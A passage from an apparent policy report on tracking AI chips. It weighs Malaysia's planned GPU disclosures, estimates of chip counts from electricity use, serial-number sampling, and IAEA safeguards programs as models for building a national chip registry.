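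The duty to declare serves American rules, and no treaty requires it. It will cover only GPUs under American export controls, so the US government can change what Malaysia counts. If BIS stopped controlling a chip model, Malaysian operators would presumably stop declaring it, even though the chip would be as powerful as before. A site with 20,000 chips from a Chinese company such as Huawei might have nothing to declare. This coverage suits a country that wants to keep its supply of Nvidia chips, but it would not suit an agreement that limits computing power.

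Malaysia's motive for counting chips depends on American pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said its possible responses to countries that tolerate evasion include downgrading their status in its export control system. This is a strong incentive as long as Malaysian data centers need American chips. Data centers accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, about $30 billion. But the incentive would weaken if the controls were lifted or if other suppliers caught up. A treaty would at least give Malaysia a reason to keep counting and other countries a right to check the count.

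Johari said the ministry also did not yet have details from operators about their clients based in China, but expected to collect them under the new requirements. An analyst at MBSB Research told The Star that this was understandable, since operators had never had to disclose their customers and confidentiality agreements prevented most of them from doing so voluntarily. He thought the first priority should be a confidential channel for reports. That seems right, because operators will delay reporting if they think a competitor might see their reports.

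The investment authority is advising data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies. That advice could make the chips harder to account for. If a landlord evicts Speedmatrix, its servers have to go to another building or another owner, and thousands of chips would move before Malaysia had a list of their serial numbers.

### Estimating chips from an electricity meter

The planned disclosures are partly meant to catch diversion by comparing power use with chip imports. If a company imports 50,000 chips and its data center uses almost no electricity, the chips are probably somewhere else. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* acknowledges some merit in the idea but objects that chips in real use don't draw a constant amount of power and that the plan has no physical audits.

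How serious the first objection is can be worked out for a data center that draws an average of 100 megawatts. Part of that power goes to cooling and electrical losses, and part of the rest may go to ordinary servers and storage. The number of AI chips is:

chips = total power × AI servers' share ÷ (overhead × power per chip)

Overhead is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. An overhead of 1.3 means the site uses 1.3 megawatts for every megawatt of computing. Power per chip includes the chip's share of its server. The values below are assumptions that cover both older chips with a light workload and the newest chips at full load.

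| | Fewest chips | Middle case | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers' share of computing power | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Overhead | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Power per chip | 2.0 kW | 1.5 kW | 1.0 kW |
| Chips at a 100 MW site | 28,600 | 46,200 | 83,300 |

A planned site in Indonesia suggests that the middle case is realistic. Anews' *Indonesia raided Megaspeed subsidiary before Nvidia fiasco* (2026) mentions a 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam that is expected to receive up to 170,000 GPUs. Counting all of the campus's power, that is 2.1 kilowatts per chip, or about 47,000 chips for 100 megawatts.

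But the same meter reading fits anywhere from 28,600 chips to almost three times as many. If the operator declared 50,000 and secretly sold 10,000, the remaining 40,000 would still be well inside that range, and nobody could detect the loss from the electricity bill.

The estimate would be narrower if the ministry knew the chip model and had a separate meter on the AI servers. The main uncertainty would then be how hard the chips were working. If the meter showed 70 megawatts and each chip drew between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, depending on the job, the site would have between 43,750 and 58,333 chips. That is a much better estimate, but its range of about 14,600 chips is still larger than the 10,000 missing chips.

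Electricity use is a weaker check when only American-controlled chips have to be declared, because exempt chips use power too. An operator could sell 10,000 declared Nvidia chips, install 10,000 exempt Chinese ones, and keep its power use about the same. It could even replace the chips with heaters, which data centers already use to test their power systems. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running 10 megawatts of heaters for a year would cost about $8.8 million, while 10,000 H100s were worth about $310 million in 2025.

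New sites will also cause false alarms, because chips can sit in crates for months while a building waits for its grid connection. Only 55 of the 117 data center projects Malaysia had approved by November 2026 were operating.

The check works much better against a company that imports chips and never installs them, because racks still in their boxes use no electricity. The alleged Indonesian case is an example. A ministry that compared the import declarations with the power bill for the same address would have noticed the mismatch without sending an inspector.

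It could also work for a whole company. Under the assumptions most favorable to Megaspeed, 136,000 running chips would draw about 163 megawatts. If the company's sites worldwide drew only 100 megawatts in total, at least 52,700 of the chips would have to be switched off or somewhere else. However, no single government has all those meter readings, and Malaysia would see only the Malaysian ones.

Changes in a site's power use over time may reveal more than its level. If a site with 50,000 busy chips loses 10,000 of them, the power its AI servers use should fall by about a fifth. The fall might have an innocent cause, such as a customer leaving, but an inspector would know which month to ask about.

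### What a site count would add

The same operator has declared 50,000 chips but has only 40,000 in the building. An inspector who has the serial numbers picks 300 at random, asks to see those chips, and finds about 60 missing. She can then estimate, with 95 percent confidence, that between 7,700 and 12,300 chips are missing from the site. The meter could not show whether any were missing. As in the Colne example, the same sample would probably reveal at least one missing chip even if only 1 percent were gone, a loss far too small to detect with the meter.

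An inspector would have to test the chips electronically as well as read the labels, because replica servers like those alleged in the Super Micro indictment would pass a quick visual inspection. With a few heaters, they might also pass the power check. The Straits Times reports that the Super Micro case involves about $2.5 billion of technology and an unnamed Southeast Asian company that served as a go-between.

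The planned disclosures, as Johari described them, include the number of GPUs but not their serial numbers. With only a total, the inspector could not find the shortage by checking a sample. She would have to count all 6,250 eight-chip servers, and an operator with two sites could move servers from one to the other between her visits.

Nvidia and the server makers should already have those serial numbers from their sales. If Malaysia required importers to file them on arrival, its customs service could compare them with the suppliers' lists, and Singapore's police could ask whether a particular server that passed through their port was still in Johor.

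## How can a state with large data centers build a registry authority?

If Malaysian importers started to file serial numbers, somebody would have to check them, and in 2026 Malaysia had no office to do it. Between September 2020 and March 2023, the IAEA helped seven governments strengthen their nuclear accounting in a pilot program. Malaysia took part, as did Saudi Arabia, which also plans very large data centers. Most of the methods could be used to account for chips. Speed is a bigger problem, because a country can import thousands of chips in much less time than it takes to set up an authority.

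### A week of advice

The shortest form of help is an advisory mission from the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS). Under the IAEA guidelines, missions are voluntary, and any state with a safeguards agreement can request one, even if it has no significant nuclear activities. A team of about four to seven people spends three to seven working days reading the country's laws, interviewing officials and visiting sites. The team usually includes a safeguards inspector from a section that isn't responsible for the host country, which should make it easier for officials to admit problems.

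States do much of the work before the visit. The IAEA encourages them to apply a year ahead. Officials then assess their own system, list its gaps and explain how they plan to close each one, including the budget and staff. This self-assessment may be the most useful part for a small authority, because it has to find out which ministry holds which records.

After the mission, the host can correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot change the recommendations. The final version, due within three months, includes a plan with targets and deadlines. The IAEA first gives it only to the authorities concerned, the contributors and relevant IAEA staff, and the host decides whether anyone else may read it. Confidentiality probably makes officials more candid, but other governments may never learn what the team found. They waited about five years to learn that Egypt's authority lacked legal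 powers, and a host could permanently withhold a similar finding in an ISSAS report.

The IAEA carried out 24 missions in 23 countries between 2004 and 2021, or fewer than two a year. At that rate, visiting every state with a safeguards agreement once would take more than a century.

### From advice to training

Training inspectors and writing regulations takes more than a week of advice. The IAEA's longer program, the Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS), supports a few countries over several years. The seven pilot countries were Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. According to the IAEA's *Progress brief*, the pilot led to new laws, regulations or procedures across these countries and improved their technical capabilities.

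Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined the first regular cycle, which runs from 2024 to 2026. An ISSAS mission identifies what each country needs, the IAEA and national officials agree on a workplan, and the IAEA looks for up to three partner countries with suitable experience. In Bangladesh, the nuclear regulator's staff received accounting training, and the program held a mock inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power plant. Ghana needed legal help, and *COMPASS Joint Review of Nuclear Safeguards Related Regulations of Ghana*, from the Embassy of Ghana in Vienna, describes a four-day workshop in February 2025 where officials from the nuclear regulator and the attorney general's department reviewed the country's nuclear law and regulations with IAEA staff.

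The published results are mostly counts of activities, of which there were 16 in 2024. The IAEA plans a long-term evaluation, but it is too early to say whether the participants' accounts have become more accurate. The program also starts slowly. Bolivia joined in January 2024 and had its ISSAS mission 14 months later. By comparison, xAI says it built the first phase of its Colossus data center, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days.

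### Small holdings that grow

To qualify for a small quantities protocol, a country must stay under certain limits, including ten tonnes of natural uranium. The protocol's original text required neither an initial report nor routine inspections, so a government could claim to be under the limits without having counted its nuclear material.

Critics argue that this left some states without a working authority. These states still had a legal duty to run a national system, but an authority with no reports to send and no inspectors to receive has little to do, and its government has little reason to staff it. The criticism is plausible but hard to prove, since a country with no reactor might have neglected its authority anyway.

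In September 2005 the Board of Governors approved a revised protocol that restored the requirement for an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 86 states had the revised protocol at the end of June 2025 and 13 still had the original. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* urges states with the original to accept the revised text, or to give up the protocol if they no longer qualify.

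Saudi Arabia's case shows why the original text was risky. The country was still under that text while building its first research reactor, and gave it up only in the year to June 2025, after completing the COMPASS pilot. The original text required a state to notify the IAEA six months before putting nuclear material into a facility. The revised text requires the state to notify the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a facility, which leaves years to prepare.

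A chip agreement might similarly exempt countries with fewer than 1,000 AI chips. If all 99 states with a small quantities protocol held 1,000 chips each, their combined 99,000 would be about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. The exemption would do little harm as long as holdings stayed small, but a country with 400 chips can pass the limit in one delivery. Two large cargo planes can carry 10,000 chips installed in servers.

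The exemption should therefore suspend inspections and monthly reports but still require import records. Without those records, a government could not tell when it had passed the limit. The exemption should also end when the government approves a large data center or an importer orders the chips. If it ended only when the chips were running, the authority would begin work with thousands of chips already in the country.

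### Britain's head start

Even a country with a large nuclear industry needs time to build a national system. When Britain left the European Union, it also left Euratom, whose inspectors had checked British plants since the 1970s. Britain already had the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and plant operators kept accounts of their nuclear material to Euratom's rules. But no British body collected those accounts, inspected the plants to Euratom's standard and reported the results to the IAEA.

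In March 2017 the British government gave notice that it would leave Euratom, and in October it introduced a bill. The Nuclear Safeguards Act, which gave the regulator its new role, became law in June 2018, and the detailed regulations followed in 2019. Britain also signed new agreements with the IAEA and with the United States, Canada and Australia, whose nuclear trade with Britain had depended on arrangements with Euratom.

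The regulator had to recruit and train inspectors, since Euratom's had done most of the routine checking. It also needed a new accounting database, the Safeguards Information Management and Reporting System. Ministers aimed for the new safeguards regime to meet Britain's obligations to the IAEA on its first day, planned for 29 March 2019, and to match Euratom's more demanding standard by the end of 2020.

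Britain postponed its departure and kept the Euratom arrangements during a transition period. The regulator took over on 31 December 2020, 45 months after the government gave notice and 21 months later than planned. It was ready by then, but the political delays had given it extra time, so nobody can know how well it would have coped in March 2019.

A country with new data centers is unlikely to have this advantage, since a developer will not hold back 50,000 chips while the authority tests its database. The country will also have no equivalent of Euratom to inherit from. British operators could report to a new office using records they had kept for decades, but many chip owners have never sent a government a list of their chips' serial numbers.

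### What has to be ready before the chips arrive

The IAEA's Milestones approach, its guidance for countries starting nuclear power programs, sets out what a government should have in place before it commits to a plant, before it invites bids and before it starts the reactor. The process usually takes 10 to 15 years. The IAEA's guide to building a national safeguards authority covers legislation first, then designating the authority, and then licensing, inspection and reporting. The guide includes a model regulation with 29 articles that a government can adapt.

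A registry could follow the same order on a shorter schedule. Suppose a country has 3,000 AI chips and a developer plans to import another 60,000, starting in 18 months.

| Months before the first large shipment | Step | The step is complete when |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 12 | Legal basis | Importers must file serial numbers, owners must register chips, and inspectors have a right of entry |
| 15 to 10 | Designated authority | One body has a director, a budget and about five trained staff |
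| 12 to 8 | Import records | Customs sends the registry every serial number, and a trial on small shipments leaves no gaps |
| 8 to 3 | First full count | Inspectors have scanned the 3,000 chips and followed up any differences |
| 3 to 0 | Practice inspection | Staff have found chips that an operator deliberately left off a test list |
| From arrival | Routine inspection | The authority visits sites at random and scans samples |
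| Within a year of arrival | International reporting | Another body can read the records and match them with an exporter's |

Establishing the legal basis is the step most likely to run late. Britain's bill spent more than eight months in Parliament, in addition to the time officials took to draft it. The country could start sooner with an import regulation under its existing customs or trade law. That regulation would cover the 60,000 new chips but probably not the 3,000 already in the country, so the country would still need the full law before the first count.

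To find the owners of those 3,000 chips, the authority could offer them 90 days to register without penalty. It should also ask chipmakers and distributors what they have sold in the country. If owners register 3,000 chips but the sales records show 3,400, the authority can ask about the other 400 by serial number while the problem is still small.

Counting early also saves work. At eight chips per server, 3,000 chips fill 375 servers, which two inspectors could scan in eight working days if together they scan 50 a day. After the new chips arrive, there will be 63,000 chips in 7,875 servers, and the same inspectors would need about 158 working days. They could sample the new chips, which would have import records, but by then old chips without records could be in the same halls.

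A state needs four things before the first large shipment of chips: a legal duty to register, a way to record each chip's serial number at the border, an authority that can act on discrepancies, and a count of the chips already in the country. Missing import records are hard to replace later, because a chip that left the country before anyone recorded its arrival will not appear as a loss. Suppliers' sales records might reveal it, but only if the suppliers cooperate and the chip came through an official channel.

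The authority can add electronic identity tests, random inspections and international reporting in the months after the chips arrive. No international body exists yet to receive the reports, but the authority should use a format that other countries can read. Shared tools have spread gradually in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA launched a secure website for national declarations in 2017 and reports that 127 states had joined it by June 2025.

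The government could use the developer's building permit to enforce the schedule, approving construction at once but allowing the first large import only after the authority confirms in writing that the four requirements are in place. The developer would have a reason to press the government to finish. It might also press the government to drop the condition, so the condition should be in the law, not in a letter from the investment ministry.

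### Who would pay, and who would train?

COMPASS depends mainly on voluntary contributions. By the time of the IAEA brief, nine governments had given money for the current cycle, and others had contributed training, study visits and advice. The IAEA warns that it needs more money to sustain the program. Funding for an ISSAS mission is more flexible, since the IAEA, the host or both can pay for it.

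Countries with large data centers are in a better financial position than most recipients of nuclear assistance because they can fund the registry with a fee on the chips. At the yearly fee of $20 per chip suggested earlier, 60,000 chips would bring in $1.2 million a year. If each chip cost about $31,000, as H100s did in 2025, the chips alone would be worth nearly $1.9 billion, and the yearly fees would be less than a tenth of a percent of that.

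The authority needs staff more than a year before the new chips arrive, but fees on the 3,000 existing chips would bring in only $60,000. The government could collect the first year's fee when the developer applies for its permit. But if the authority lost $1.2 million whenever a project fell through, it would have a financial interest in seeing projects approved. The treasury should therefore guarantee the authority's starting budget and keep the fee whether or not the project goes ahead.

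Foreign donors would be more useful in countries with a few hundred chips, where a fee would not pay one salary. They could also provide training that is hard for any one country to organize. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA trained more than 358 experts from 147 states. Its longer traineeships for young professionals, which began in 1983, have taken only 191 people from 75 states.

No equivalent organization exists for chips, so a new authority would have to get its training from several sources. A server maker can show inspectors how to read and test its machines, but it should not help choose the sites, because it may have sold the chips they are looking for. Customs officers can explain how importers falsify papers. The country's nuclear authority, if it has one, may be the most neglected source. Its staff already know how to close a material balance and follow up a discrepancy. Malaysia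 and Saudi Arabia have both recently received international help with those skills.

As in COMPASS, an experienced country could partner with one that is just starting. If Malaysia's registry works, Indonesian officials could probably learn more about tracing chips through resellers from Malaysian officials than from those of a country where a few large companies own most of the chips.

### Should suppliers make a registry a condition of sale?

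Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has expected its members to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states only if all the buyer's nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards. Countries that export chips could likewise refuse large shipments to a country without a working registry. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already considers how well a country enforces export controls when it reviews license applications, but that is a looser test than whether the country knows how many chips it has.

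The main argument for a condition is timing. A government waiting for 60,000 chips has a strong reason to pass a law and hire inspectors, but much less reason once the chips are running. Suppliers could also raise the limit on chips in steps. A country might receive up to 2,000 chips when it starts to record imports and up to 20,000 after its first full count, with no fixed limit after outside reviewers have watched a successful inspection.

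The objection is that this would turn capacity-building into control by the suppliers. The United States would decide whether Malaysia's registry was good enough, and could change its mind for reasons unrelated to the registry. The fear is reasonable, because BIS suspended its ownership rule as part of a trade truce with China. The nuclear suppliers also exempted India from their own condition in 2008, at the urging of the United States, although India had nuclear weapons and kept part of its program outside safeguards.

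The supplier might also ask for more information than it needs. Serial numbers and inspection results are enough to check that 60,000 chips are in the country, so it doesn't need the names of cloud customers. Handing over those names would give a foreign government a view of AI work at the host's companies, but the host may find the demand hard to refuse while the chips are waiting at the supplier's warehouse.

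The United States would also be asking other countries to keep a registry of AI chips when it keeps none for the chips on its own territory. Until it has one, it could hardly present a registry as a normal duty of a responsible state. A host country might fairly ask for the same information about American data centers, or at least for the exporter's list of the chips it has shipped.

A state that asks for an ISSAS mission knows that it controls who reads the report. A condition that let a bad report stop a $1.9 billion shipment would give officials a strong reason to hide weaknesses from the advisers or not invite them. The people who help a country build its registry should therefore not decide whether it gets chips, and the supplier should not be entitled to their report.

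Attaching a condition to large shipments seems justified if the exporters publish the test in advance and let reviewers from several countries apply it. The test should be narrow enough that a host country can pass it without adopting American foreign policy. It should also require the host to register all its advanced chips, whoever made them. Repairs and replacement parts should be exempt, so that a dispute over paperwork does not gradually shut down a working data center.

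Even a fair condition would be much less effective if another supplier ignored it. A government that did not want inspectors in its data centers could buy Chinese chips, if China had enough to export and the chips were good enough for the data centers' customers. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem before they agreed on common rules. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but it would be less likely to adopt a chip condition that Washington had written alone.
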